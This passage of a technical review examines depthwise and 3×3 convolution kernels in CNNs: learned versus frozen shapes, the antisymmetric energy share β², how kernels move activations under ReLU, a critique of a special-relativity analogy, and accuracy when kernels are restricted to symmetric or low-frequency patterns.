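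High accuracy with frozen kernels is also limited evidence for special shapes, because random kernels can do nearly as well, as Gavrikov and Keuper found in some architectures. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) split the convolutions of ResNets into depthwise and 1×1 steps and trained only the 1×1 weights. The random depthwise kernels came close to trained ones on CIFAR and ImageNet, and the gap disappeared as the networks became wider. ConvMixer gave similar results. *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that ConvMixer does about as well even when each frozen kernel has a single nonzero weight in a random position, so that it only shifts its channel.

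Variety among the kernels seems to matter more than their shape in these experiments. When Cazenavette and colleagues applied the same nine random kernels to every channel, accuracy fell sharply. Identical blurs did even worse, and kernels that copied each pixel unchanged failed badly. The transfer experiments with ConvNeXt didn't include a comparison with frozen random kernels, so it's unclear how much of the preserved accuracy depends on the learned shapes.

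### From thousands of kernels to eight

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set of shapes that could replace all the kernels in a trained network. They took 50 shapes from an autoencoder like the earlier one and replaced each kernel f in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest match of the form

a·f′ + b

where f′ is one of the 50 shapes, a scales it and b is a constant added to every weight. They then removed shapes one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss did the least damage. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until only about eight remained. A second search, which added close variants of the ten best shapes, produced the final eight.

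Replacing all 6,624 kernels with versions of these eight shapes, without retraining, lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.0% to 76.7%. In ConvNeXt V2 Huge, which has nearly 50,000 kernels, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. The same eight shapes also worked in HorNet Tiny, whose blocks are quite different, where accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.0%.

Eight random shapes gave about 0.1% accuracy, which is chance level with 1,000 categories. Babaiee and colleagues treat this result as strong evidence for their eight shapes. However, ten shapes taken at even intervals from the autoencoder gave only 1.0% in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, even though they came from the same family as the successful ones. A trained network breaks down when its kernels change too much, so a test without retraining shows how closely the replacements match the originals and is weak evidence about which shapes a network could learn to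 use.

Training with the eight shapes frozen is more informative:

| Network | Ordinary training | Ordinary training after pretraining | Eight frozen shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 79.7% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 82.5% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 84.3% | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 84.5% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.3% | – | 81.8% |

The eight shapes lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but on small datasets they raised it considerably. On Pets, ConvNeXt Femto reached 66.4%, compared with 36.3% in ordinary training, and on a set of about 2,000 flower photographs it reached 77.7%, compared with 66.0%. With the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network (96.3% against 96.9%). A few thousand photographs may be too few to learn good kernels from. As with the transfer experiments, the natural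 comparison would be with a network trained around eight frozen random shapes, but it is missing.

### What the eight shapes are

Filters 1 to 4 in the published set are small differences between neighbouring pixels, one for each side of the centre. Filters 5 and 6 are wider first derivatives, horizontal and vertical, centred on the middle pixel. Filter 7 sharpens the image, and Filter 8 is a small Gaussian blur.

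Babaiee and colleagues published all 49 weights of each filter, which makes it possible to calculate β². Lindeberg and colleagues counted how many of the kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny are closest to each type:

| Filters | Shape | β² | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Off-centre differences | 0.69 to 0.82 | 674 | 10% |
| 5 and 6 | Centred first derivatives | 0.98 and above | 859 | 13% |
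| 7 | Sharpening | under 0.01 | 915 | 14% |
| 8 | Gaussian | under 0.01 | 4,176 | 63% |

About 77% of the kernels are therefore closest to an almost perfectly symmetric shape. If every kernel matched its type exactly, the average β² would be about 0.21, compared with 0.80 for random 7×7 kernels.

These values of β² leave out the constant b. Adding 0.1 to every weight of the centred horizontal derivative, whose largest weight is 0.54, lowers its β² from 1.00 to 0.67. A network limited to eight shapes can therefore still have kernels with many different degrees of symmetry. The constant also affects the output, because it adds a multiple of the local sum of the input, which varies across the image. A later bias adds the same number at every position, so it can't generally compensate for b, although Lindeberg and colleagues consider b unimportant on the grounds that it can.

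The centred vertical derivative is much more common than the horizontal one, with 705 kernels against 154. This may be related to the horizontal bands in the last layers of other classifiers, but nobody seems to have tested the connection.

### Smoothed differences

Lindeberg and colleagues asked whether simple formulas could replace the eight learned filters. Their starting point is scale-space theory, which studies images at different levels of blur and derives the Gaussian and its derivatives from general requirements, such as treating all positions alike. Because a kernel has separate pixels, they use a discrete version of the Gaussian:

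T(n; σ) = e^(−σ²) I_n(σ²)

Here n is the distance from the centre in pixels, σ sets the width, and I_n is a modified Bessel function, a standard function available in mathematical software. Multiplying a horizontal T by a vertical one gives the two-dimensional version. The eight models are then:

- Filters 1 to 4: the difference between T and a copy of itself shifted by one pixel, in each of the four directions.
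- Filters 5 and 6: half the difference between the values of T on either side of each pixel, horizontally or vertically.
- Filter 7: the original image minus γ∇²T, where ∇² adds up the horizontal and vertical second differences and γ ≈ 0.5.
- Filter 8: T itself.

One row is enough to show how the operators work. With σ = 0.61, the width fitted to Filter 8, the middle five values are:

```
T                       0.01   0.13   0.71   0.13   0.01
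off-centre difference   0.12   0.58  -0.58  -0.12  -0.01
centred difference      0.06   0.35   0.00  -0.35  -0.06
```

The off-centre difference has its two peaks on adjacent pixels, so its midpoint lies half a pixel from the kernel's centre. The centred difference has a zero between its peaks. Filters 5 and 6 are more spread out because they use a larger σ, around 0.9 to 1.1.

The Gaussian is very narrow. In two dimensions, its central weight is 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.51, so about half of the output comes from a single pixel of the layer's input. When Lindeberg and colleagues let the network adjust σ separately for each kernel, the average σ for this type rose to about 0.8, with a wide spread. Even so, a kernel can be a nearly perfect symmetric blur and still use very little information from the surrounding pixels.

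The two differences also show how a few shapes could be combined to make many others. Adding the two horizontal off-centre differences gives a multiple of the centred one, and subtracting them gives a second difference, which detects bars. A weighted sum of horizontal and vertical derivatives gives a derivative at any angle, by the cosine rule described earlier. A network with no diagonal kernels could therefore still have units tuned to diagonal edges. Lindeberg and colleagues caution, however, that each depthwise kernel acts on a different channel, so the 1×1 convolution combines outputs from different signals instead of combining the kernels themselves.

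The formulas fit some filters much better than others. The model of Filter 1 has two equal and opposite peaks, but the learned filter's peaks are 0.94 and −0.23, which makes it closer to a one-pixel shift than to a derivative. The models of Filters 1 to 4 have a β² of about 0.5, well below the learned filters' 0.69 to 0.82.

Accuracy shows the effect of this mismatch. Lindeberg and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the widths, and the best matched the spatial spread of each model to that of the learned filter. Putting these models into the trained network without retraining gave 65.7%, well below the 76.7% from the eight learned shapes. After training with frozen kernels, the difference almost vanished:

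| Kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Accuracy, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| All trainable | 82.79% |
| Eight learned shapes, frozen | 82.70% |
| Eight formulas, frozen | 82.55% |
| Eight formulas, trainable widths | 82.61% |

The network evidently doesn't need the exact learned weights. But the good result after training doesn't show that the formulas match those weights closely, because the rest of the network had 300 passes through the data to adapt to the formulas.

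### Do the proportions change with depth?

A network could use the same few filter shapes at every depth and still show the trend that Frija-Altarac found in VGG16 and ResNet50. For example, if derivatives made up 40% of the filters in an early layer and 5% of those in a deep one, the deep layer would be much more symmetric even if both layers used the same eight shapes.

The counts for the whole of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny cannot settle this, because most of its kernels are in deep layers. The first six depthwise layers contain only 864 of the 6,624 kernels. All 864 could be derivatives, since the network has 1,533 derivatives in total.

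Babaiee and colleagues sorted the kernels layer by layer. In ConvNeXt V2, on-centre and off-centre kernels dominate the early layers. Their share falls with depth, as does that of the first derivatives, while crosses become more common and make up almost all of the recognised kernels in the last layer. Babaiee and colleagues show these shares in bar charts without exact figures.

The decline in derivatives fits the symmetry trend, but the increase in crosses mostly replaces one symmetric shape with another. An ideal cross has full square symmetry, as a DoG does. The versions of ConvNeXt V2 divide their kernels differently between these two types, but counting centred kernels and crosses of the same sign together removes most of the difference.

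ConvNeXt V2 also starts differently from VGG16, because most filters in its first depthwise layers already have symmetric shapes. ConvNeXt still begins with oriented filters, though, because the layer that cuts the image into patches learns Gabor-like ones. Babaiee and colleagues left that layer out of their analysis. With it included, the largest change would probably come at the start, followed by a smaller drift towards symmetry.

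In EfficientNet-B4, an older depthwise network with many 5×5 kernels, on-centre and off-centre kernels are again the most common, followed by first derivatives, but crosses are rare throughout. Most kernels in its first 5×5 layer match none of the known types. Solid squares suddenly become common in a later layer. They sit towards one corner of the kernel, so they are not symmetric about its centre. Babaiee and colleagues suggest this is because a larger square does not fit neatly in the middle of a 5×5 grid. Such squares tend to appear in layers that begin a new group of blocks, where networks often use a stride of 2, so uneven padding might also contribute.

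In HorNet Tiny, the 14th layer has almost no recognisable kernels, although the neighbouring layers look normal, and the researchers could not explain why. The proportions are usually similar across different sizes of the same architecture, so a trend in one ConvNeXt is likely to appear in others, but it may not appear in a different architecture.

Even ConvNeXt seems to work about as well when the proportions of filter shapes don't change with depth. In the experiment with man-made and natural objects, Babaiee and colleagues also shuffled the frozen kernels randomly across layers, which removes any trend with depth, and accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 86.2%. When they repeated the kernels from just the first three layers through the rest of the network, accuracy stayed at 86.9%. The deep layers worked just as well with the early layers' mix of shapes, at least when the channel-mixing weights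 could adapt to it.

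## How symmetric and antisymmetric kernels move information under ReLU

Frija-Altarac and Toews describe the effect of each kind of kernel on an activation map as motion. Symmetric kernels spread a pattern out around a fixed centre, while antisymmetric kernels followed by ReLU move it in one direction, at a speed that depends on β², the antisymmetric share. This description works well for a single bright pixel and the simplest 3×3 kernels, but less well for larger patterns and other kernels. Little beyond one approximate fit supports their comparison with special relativity.

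The examples below follow Frija-Altarac and Toews in using strict convolution, which rotates the kernel 180 degrees before applying it. A single bright pixel then becomes a copy of the kernel. Without the rotation, the same kernels would move everything in the opposite direction.

### One bright pixel in one dimension

The smallest case is a row of pixels and a kernel of two weights. Every such kernel is a mixture of the sum, [1, 1], and the difference, [−1, 1]. Here is what happens to a single bright pixel under the sum, under the difference with ReLU, and under a difference whose sign alternates from layer to layer:

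```
             [1, 1]          [-1, 1]        alternating
start           1             1                 1
step 1        1   1             1                 1
step 2      1   2   1             1             1
step 3    1   3   3   1             1             1
```

The output of a two-weight kernel falls halfway between the input pixels, so each step covers half a pixel.

The sum kernel produces the binomial triangle, in which each entry is the number of paths to its position. Frija-Altarac and Toews call this diffusion. After many steps the values approach a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of √t/2 pixels after t steps. (They give √t, which is correct in half-pixel units.) After 100 steps the outermost values are 50 pixels from the start, but the standard deviation is only 5 pixels. ReLU has no effect because none of the values are negative.

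The difference kernel turns the pixel into a −1 on the left and a 1 on the right. ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so the pixel in effect moves half a pixel to the right. Repeating the kernel moves the pixel steadily in that direction, which is translation. Reversing the kernel's sign at every layer moves the pixel back and forth, which they call vibration.

In an untrained network the signs would be random. Shukla and Toews treat each layer as an independent choice that goes left with probability α, so the chance of L left steps in N layers is

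P(L) = C(N, L) · α^L · (1 − α)^(N−L)

where C(N, L) is the number of ways to choose which L layers go left. With ten layers and α = ½, the pixel ends where it started about 25% of the time and moves the same way throughout 0.2% of the time. Shukla and Toews call the first outcome pure vibration and describe it as the most probable path. But strict alternation accounts for only 2 of the 1,024 possible sequences, exactly as many as steady movement does. Most of the pixels that return have simply wandered back.

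A single pixel is also a special case. The difference kernel leaves only one edge of anything wider. This is a bar five pixels long under the three-weight kernel (−1, 0, 1):

```
bar            0  1  1  1  1  1  0  0
before ReLU   -1 -1  0  0  0  1  1  0
after ReLU     0  0  0  0  0  1  1  0
next layer     0  0  0  0  0  0  1  1
```

The first layer discards most of the bar, and what travels from then on is a marker for its right-hand end.

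### The centre of mass in two dimensions

To extend the account to images, Frija-Altarac and Toews follow the centre of mass of the activation map, which is the average position of its pixels weighted by their values:

E[x, y] = Σ (x, y) · I(x, y) / Σ I(x, y)

They argue that a symmetric kernel leaves the image's centre of mass where it is. An image is a sum of bright pixels, and the kernel spreads each one evenly around its old position because the kernel's own centre of mass is at its middle.

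The argument is sound for kernels with no negative weights, such as blurs. It fails for some others, because adding up the effects of separate pixels is legitimate only if ReLU removes nothing. Take this kernel, which has square symmetry, and two neighbouring pixels with values 1 and 2:

```
 kernel         input      before ReLU     after ReLU
 0 -1  0       0 0 0 0      0 -1 -2  0      0 0 0 0
-1  2 -1       0 1 2 0     -1  0  3 -2      0 0 3 0
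 0 -1  0       0 0 0 0      0 -1 -2  0      0 0 0 0
```

The centre of mass starts two-thirds of the way from the first pixel to the second and ends on the second, so a symmetric kernel has moved it by a third of a pixel. The proof also divides by zero for kernels whose weights sum to zero, such as the pattern D_{2,2}. The theorem therefore covers the sum component well, but not symmetric kernels in general.

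For an antisymmetric kernel K_a, ReLU keeps only the positive weights when the input is a single pixel. The displacement is then the centre of mass of those weights:

displacement = Σ (x, y) · max(0, K_a(x, y)) / Σ max(0, K_a(x, y))

The Prewitt operator has all its positive weights in the right-hand column, so it moves the pixel one place to the right, the farthest a 3×3 kernel can move it in one layer. A k×k kernel can move it at most (k − 1)/2 pixels per layer, and does so when all the positive weights lie along one edge.

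Frija-Altarac and Toews say that antisymmetric kernels "generally" displace the centre of mass, but there are exceptions. They mention the saddle D_{1,1}, whose positive weights sit in opposite corners and balance. The positive weights also balance in D_{1,2}, D_{2,1} and the difference between the two line patterns. Of the six independent antisymmetric 3×3 patterns listed earlier, only the two gradients move a single pixel when used on their own. The other four also have a β² of 1, so a high β² does not guarantee movement.

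A one-pixel shift kernel has the opposite mismatch, since its β² is 0.75 but it moves everything at the full speed of one pixel per layer. In the simulations in Frija-Altarac's thesis, it moved a disc exactly 100 pixels in 100 steps without changing its width. The purely antisymmetric part of the same kernel erased all of the disc except its right-hand edge.

### What ReLU adds to the movement

Most of the simulations repeatedly apply a kernel that mixes the sum component and the horizontal gradient, each scaled to an energy of 1, in the proportions that give a chosen β². The table shows how many pixels the centre of mass moved in ten steps with a 3×3 kernel, starting from a single bright pixel. The absolute-value row comes from a variant that makes negative values positive instead of setting them to zero. The last row shows the prediction from relativity, which is ten times β.

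| β² | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ReLU | 0 | 4.71 | 7.72 | 8.86 | 10.00 |
| No activation function | 0 | 4.71 | 7.45 | 4.69 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 4.71 | 7.65 | 8.53 | 0 |
| 10β | 0 | 5.00 | 7.07 | 8.66 | 10.00 |

The first three rows agree at low β² for a simple reason. Each row of the mixed kernel has the weights s − a, s and s + a, where s comes from the sum component and a from the gradient. As long as a is no larger than s, no weight is negative and ReLU has nothing to remove. The limit is the kernel with rows (0, 1, 2), whose β² is 0.4. Up to that point, each step moves the centre of mass by

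[(s + a) − (s − a)] / 3s = 2a/3s = 0.816 · ‖K_a‖/‖K_s‖ pixels

At β² = 0.25, the ratio ‖K_a‖/‖K_s‖ is 0.577, which gives a movement of 0.471 pixels per step, or 4.71 pixels in ten steps. A lopsided blur is enough to produce this movement, and any linear filter would do the same.

Above 0.4 the left-hand weight turns negative, and the activation function starts to matter. Without an activation function, displacement peaks at β² = 0.5 among the five ratios and falls to zero at 1, where the kernel is a pure gradient. This kernel turns the pixel into −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and later steps keep the two sides equal in size. Frija-Altarac and Toews weight positions by absolute value, so the two sides balance. With signed values, the weights would add up to zero and the centre of mass would be undefined.

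Taking absolute values also gives zero at β² = 1. After ten steps, equally bright pixels lie 6 and 10 places from the start on both sides. An activation function can therefore carry a signal one way only if it discards the part that would go the other way, as ReLU does. Making every value positive is not enough.

Frija-Altarac and Toews say the speed is linearly related to the ratio of antisymmetric to total energy. But their graph plots the square of the distance against β², and a straight line there means speed is proportional to β, the square root of the energy ratio. The difference is large for mostly symmetric kernels. A kernel with a quarter of its energy in the gradient moves the pixel at almost half the maximum speed, rather than a quarter.

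### A disc over 100 steps

The thesis also follows a disc with a radius of 19 pixels through 100 steps. It measures the centre and standard deviation only along the disc's middle row. At the start, the centre is at 0 and the standard deviation is about 11 pixels.

| β² | Centre after 1 step | After 25 steps | After 100 steps | Spread after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.05 |
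| 0.25 | 0.47 | 11.79 | 47.14 | 12.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 20.23 | 81.32 | 10.45 |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 35.59 | 102.21 | 7.95 |
| 1 | 18.83 | 43.10 | 117.89 | 1.85 |

At β² = 0, the disc blurs in place. At β² = 0.25, it travels 47 pixels and blurs slightly less. At β² = 1, nearly all of the disc disappears in the first step, except for a thin line at its right-hand edge. This line then moves almost exactly one pixel per step. When the gradient alternates in sign, the disc with β² = 0.25 is back at its starting point after 100 steps, while the thin line at β² = 1 stays within about two pixels of the disc's original right-hand edge.

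The centre of mass can overstate how far values move. No value can travel more than one pixel per step under a 3×3 kernel, yet at β² = 0.75 the centre moves 35.59 pixels in 25 steps. The kernel keeps weakening or deleting the left side of the disc, so the average position of what remains shifts right faster than any value travels. Likewise, the jump to 18.83 at β² = 1 comes almost entirely from deletion. This problem is much smaller for a single bright pixel, because there is no wide pattern to erase.

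### The comparison with special relativity

In special relativity, a particle's total energy E combines its rest energy mc² and a momentum term pc like two sides of a right triangle:

E² = (mc²)² + (pc)²

A kernel's energy splits the same way, into ‖K_s‖² and ‖K_a‖². Frija-Altarac and Toews therefore match the symmetric part with rest energy and the antisymmetric part with momentum. The maximum displacement per layer replaces the speed of light, c. They presented the paper as a poster at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2026. Its supplement still calls the two parts rest energy and kinetic energy.

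Relativity uses β for a particle's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, v/c, and defines the Lorentz factor as γ = 1/√(1 − β²). Putting the kernel's β² into that formula gives

γ² = 1/(1 − β²) = 1 + ‖K_a‖²/‖K_s‖²

which has the same form as the relativistic γ² = 1 + p²/(mc)². Frija-Altarac and Toews conclude from this that v/c = ‖K_a‖/‖K‖. But the formula follows from the definition of β² alone, and it would hold for anything one can split into two orthogonal parts, including kernels that never move anything. It contains no information about speed. Whether a kernel displaces a pattern by a fraction β of the maximum is a separate, empirical claim, and the simulations have to carry it.

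For a single pixel and 3×3 kernels, the prediction is fairly accurate, with an error of at most 0.65 pixels out of 10 at the ratios tested. Shukla and Toews ran the same ten-step simulation and plotted displacement against β. They acknowledge that the curve follows the prediction closely but not exactly, because pixels move more slowly than predicted at some ratios and faster at others.

The match does not extend to other kernel sizes:

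- With 2×2 kernels, the pixel moves at ‖K_a‖/‖K_s‖ times the maximum speed until it reaches the maximum at β² = 0.5, where relativity predicts 71% of it. Beyond that point it cannot go any faster.
- With 5×5 kernels, even the pure gradient falls short of the maximum. Its positive weights occupy two columns instead of one, and their centre of mass is 1.62 pixels from the middle, while the limit is 2.

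If the movement followed a law like the one in relativity, kernel size should not matter. The formula for low β² suggests why 3×3 kernels match such a law best. In that formula, displacement grows with ‖K_a‖/‖K_s‖, which in the analogy corresponds to momentum divided by rest energy rather than speed. For 3×3 kernels, the factor of 0.816 happens to keep displacement close to β over the range where the formula applies, and the kernel's width then limits it to one pixel. For 2×2 kernels the factor is 1, so the curve rises too steeply.

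The accuracy of the predicted speed also depends on the pattern. At β² = 0.5, the disc moves at 0.81 pixels per step, compared with a predicted 0.71. At β² = 0.75, its centre of mass at first moves more than 40% faster than the supposed speed of light.

Shukla and Toews also describe the disc's narrowing as reminiscent of length contraction, in which a fast-moving object appears shorter in its direction of travel by a factor of √(1 − β²). At β² = 0.5 that factor is 0.71, which would reduce the spread from about 11 pixels to about 8, but the measured spread after 100 steps is 10.45. The narrowing also builds up gradually, from 10.89 after the first step, whereas length contraction depends only on speed. At β² = 0.25 the disc does not narrow. The text of the thesis reports a fall from 11 to 10.83, but the figure beside it gives 12.17, so the disc grew wider, though less than under pure diffusion.

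The rest of the 2026 paper extends the analogy to the Schrödinger equation and the expansion of the universe. Shukla and Toews say these parallels are mathematical and conceptual, not claims of physical identity. The parallels rest on properties of Gaussian blurring that image researchers have studied for decades, and the demonstrations use a standard blob detector instead of trained kernels. None of this is evidence for or against β² as a predictor of movement in a network.

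A gradient kernel followed by ReLU keeps one side of a pattern and shifts it by up to one pixel. Adding a sum component to the kernel preserves more of the pattern but slows its movement. This is the useful part of the account, and it doesn't depend on relativity.

### From one channel to a real layer

All these simulations send one map through one kernel, usually the same kernel at every step. A network applies ReLU only after summing over all the input channels, which changes which values are set to zero. Suppose two channels contain the same bright pixel, and a filter applies (−1, 0, 1) to one and (1, 1, 1) to the other. The sum is (0, 1, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the centre of mass moves two-thirds of a pixel. If ReLU were applied to each channel before summing, the results would be (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Their sum is (1, 1, 2), and the centre of mass would move only a quarter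 of a pixel.

Hundreds of channels can preserve or cancel one another's values in this way, so the β² of one kernel does not determine where its input ends up. Each output channel also feeds many kernels in the next layer, which may point in different directions. A bright spot therefore follows many paths at once, and the cosine rule described earlier weakens it along some of them.

The other missing parts of a network matter too:

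- A learned bias changes the threshold for deletion. A bias of 1 turns −1, 0, 1 into 0, 1, 2, and it also raises the empty background to 1, which pulls the centre of mass towards the middle of the map.
- Normalisation, which rescales each channel and usually shifts its average, can move values across zero in the same way.
- A shortcut of the kind in ResNet50 lets one copy of a pattern stay in place while another moves.
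- Pooling changes the scale. After one round of 2×2 max pooling, a step of one pixel covers two pixels of the earlier map.

Frija-Altarac and Toews could add these parts one at a time and see how much of the displacement curve remains. A more direct test would be to shift a small patch of activity in the input to one layer of a trained VGG16, or brighten a single position, and record how far the centre of mass moves in each output channel. Comparing those distances with the kernels' β² would show whether the single-channel rule has any predictive value inside a network.

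## What accuracy survives when kernels are restricted

The account of movement relied mainly on the sum component and the two gradient components. Frija-Altarac and Toews also trained networks with only those three patterns, and the networks kept most of their accuracy. Other researchers have forced every kernel in a network to be symmetric, usually to save weights. These experiments show what a network can learn to do without, which may differ from what an ordinary network uses.

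### Training a few cosine patterns

In an ordinary layer, training adjusts all nine weights of a 3×3 kernel separately. In a DCT layer, the nine cosine patterns D_i stay fixed, and training adjusts only how much of each goes into the kernel:

K = Σ_i ω_i D_i

With all nine coefficients ω_i, the layer can produce any kernel. Leaving out patterns limits the possible shapes. With the sum alone, every kernel is a uniform block. With the sum and the two gradients, every kernel is a sloping plane:

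```
s-a-b    s-b    s+a-b
s-a      s      s+a
s-a+b    s+b    s+a+b
```

Such a kernel can blur, detect edges at any angle or combine the two, but it cannot detect bars or have a centre that contrasts with its surroundings.

*Harmonic Convolutional Networks based on Discrete Cosine Transform* describes an earlier version of the layer, which applies the fixed patterns to each input channel and then learns a weighted sum of the results. Adding up the weighted patterns first would give the same result. Keeping only the one, three or six lowest-frequency patterns makes the network smaller.

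Frija-Altarac trained VGG16 and the much smaller ResNet20 from scratch on CIFAR-100, adding patterns from the lowest frequency upwards. A reverse test on VGG16 kept the highest frequencies instead. These are the accuracies:

| Patterns kept | VGG16, lowest | VGG16, highest | ResNet20, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 2.7% | 43.0% |
| 3 | 66.6% | 30.6% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 68.2% | – | 64.1% |
| 5 | – | 48.4% | – |
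| 6 | 71.6% | 53.5% | 66.8% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 65.7% | 67.6% |
| 9 (all) | 73.0% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

Restricting kernels to the sum and the gradients preserves 91% of the full accuracy in VGG16 and 92% in ResNet20, with a third of the usual weights in each kernel. For any given number of patterns, low-frequency patterns give higher accuracy than high-frequency ones.

The thesis goes further and describes the three patterns as "accounting for" over 90% of performance. That wording fits badly with the reverse test, in which VGG16 still reaches 53.5%, or 73% of its full accuracy, without any of the three. The 91% and 73% measure how much of its full accuracy a network reaches with each group of patterns alone. They add up to more than 100% because the groups can partly replace each other, so they are not shares of one total.

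Pooling may help a network without the sum and gradients pick up some coarse structure. It halves the width of the feature map several times, so a pattern that is coarse for an early layer becomes fine for a later one.

The sum alone reaches 63% of full accuracy in ResNet20, compared with 44% in VGG16. ResNet20's shortcuts could explain the difference. They carry an unblurred copy of the map past each block, and subtracting a blurred copy from it gives a centre-surround detector. VGG16 has no shortcuts, so all the channels in a layer have gone through the same number of blurs.

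### Cutting patterns out of a trained network

Frija-Altarac and Toews also started with VGG16 and ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet. They kept only the lowest few patterns in each 3×3 kernel and retrained the remaining coefficients for eight passes through the data.

Deleting the patterns reduced accuracy sharply, but most of the recovery came in the first pass of retraining. With three patterns, the networks returned to between 92% and 94% of their original accuracy. The thesis gives the higher figure for VGG16 and the lower one for ResNet50, but a caption in the paper reverses them.

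The discrepancy is small, but it changes how the two networks compare. The three patterns hold a smaller share of the kernel energy in ResNet50 than in VGG16, so ResNet50 lost more energy. It also recovered less accuracy than VGG16 if the thesis is right, but more if the caption is right. Either way, ResNet50 recovered over 90% of its accuracy after losing 38% of the energy in its 3×3 kernels, so energy is a poor guide to how much accuracy a network can recover.

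Frija-Altarac concludes that the higher frequencies have only a minor effect. That is true of the retrained networks, but the original networks depended on the deleted patterns, as the sharp fall in accuracy before retraining shows. ConvNeXt also lost far more accuracy when eight shapes replaced its trained kernels than when it was trained with those shapes in place.

### Symmetry in every layer

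If every kernel has square symmetry, a quarter turn of the image rotates the output of each convolution by a quarter turn too. ReLU and ordinary pooling preserve this relationship, and pooling over the entire final map removes the rotation. The network therefore gives the same answer for an image and its rotated copy, as *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* explains.

That study trained a small network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. Left-right symmetry slightly raised test accuracy, from 68.9% to 69.7%, with about two-thirds of the weights. Square symmetry lowered test accuracy to 58.7% and training accuracy from 93.2% to 63.8%, so the restricted network could not fit even its training images.

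Hamadouche and Sellathurai (2026), in *Leveraging Kernel Symmetry for Joint Compression and Error Mitigation*, compared more kinds of symmetry. They wanted to send networks over noisy radio links using less data, so they trained three-layer networks whose kernels repeat the same few weights. These are the accuracies before transmission on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits:

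| Restriction on every kernel | Free weights out of 9 | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 77.7% | 98.2% |
| Left-right symmetry | 6 | 72.9% | 95.6% |
| Up-down symmetry | 6 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| Point symmetry | 5 | 66.1% | 90.8% |
| A half turn reverses every sign | 4 | 72.9% | 98.8% |
| Quarter-turn symmetry | 3 | 58.2% | 77.9% |

In a 3×3 kernel, quarter-turn symmetry, square symmetry and a rule that weights depend only on distance from the centre all impose the same constraint. Hamadouche and Sellathurai tested the distance rule separately, and the networks scored 57.4% and 72.6% even though the rules are equivalent. Differences of a few points in the table may therefore be due to chance, especially on MNIST.

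The sign-reversing kernels did much better than the point-symmetric ones on both datasets, despite having fewer free weights. They all have a β² of 1 and no sum component. Turning an image upside down reverses the sign of their output before ReLU, so ReLU keeps the values it would have deleted for the upright image. The network can therefore tell the two images apart, whereas one with point-symmetric kernels and pooling over the whole map cannot.

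A three-layer network can thus classify images reasonably well without any symmetric kernels. This is some evidence against the idea that symmetric kernels are essential in the later layers, but three layers are too few to test what happens deep in VGG16.

Restricting kernels reduces accuracy less in some larger networks. *Symmetric Convolutional Filters* (Agrawal, Sumana and Nandy, 2022) mixed four types of filter in each layer: left-right symmetric, up-down symmetric, square-symmetric and a variant of the square-symmetric type with negative coefficients. In ResNet-56, this halved the number of weights and raised the CIFAR-10 error from 6.97% to 7.24%. Using only the last two types cut the weights to a third of the original number and raised the error to 8.38%.

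The mixture avoids forcing one symmetry on the whole network. An up-down symmetric kernel can still distinguish left from right, and a left-right symmetric one can distinguish up from down. These results therefore don't show that a deep network works well when all its kernels have square symmetry.

Agrawal and colleagues found a similar trade-off in two other networks. With the four-way mixture, GoogleNet's CIFAR-10 error rose from 4.59% to 4.90% with 31% fewer weights, and DenseNet-121's rose from 4.24% to 5.64% with 15% fewer. The savings were smaller because both networks have many 1×1 kernels, which have no shape to restrict.

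### Whether the cost depends on the layer

If deeper kernels have more use for symmetry, imposing it there should cost less than imposing it near the input. Dzhezyan and Cecotti came close to testing this in SymNet, which has two convolutional layers with 5×5 kernels. They trained it on four sets of handwritten digits, five times for each design. These are the average accuracies when the kernels must have square symmetry:

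| Digits | No restriction | First layer only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.23% | 97.93% | 97.21% |
| Bangla | 96.64% | 95.84% | 94.33% |
| Devanagari | 97.00% | 96.38% | 95.61% |
| Oriya | 95.52% | 95.26% | 94.34% |

On all four datasets, restricting the second layer as well lowered accuracy more than restricting the first did. The trend would suggest the opposite, but the comparison is uneven. The first layer has 5 kernels and the second has 50, so restricting the first removes 95 free weights and restricting the second removes another 950. Dzhezyan and Cecotti also never restricted the second layer alone.

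Their sign-reversing kernels again did better than the square-symmetric ones. Using them in both layers reduced the number of convolutional weights from 1,375 to 660, while accuracy on the Oriya digits fell only from 95.52% to 95.46%.

SymNet lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on MNIST with square symmetry in both layers, while Hamadouche and Sellathurai's network lost about 20. One likely reason is that SymNet ends in fully connected layers with separate weights for each position, so it can still distinguish a 6 from a 9 by where the features are. The other network pools over the whole map, which removes that information. How much accuracy a network loses with symmetric kernels therefore also depends on the rest of its architecture.

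Agrawal and colleagues tested symmetry in only the first layer of ResNeXt-29, a relative of ResNet with 64 first-layer filters. Making all 64 square-symmetric raised the CIFAR-10 error only from 4.40% to 4.52%, even though no filter could then respond more strongly to vertical edges than to horizontal ones. Requiring only up-down symmetry raised it to 4.89%. The difference between the two results is probably chance, because every square-symmetric kernel also has up-down symmetry, so the stricter rule should not give a lower error. The small increase from square symmetry fits the experiments with frozen first layers, in which later layers could make up for the missing edge detectors.

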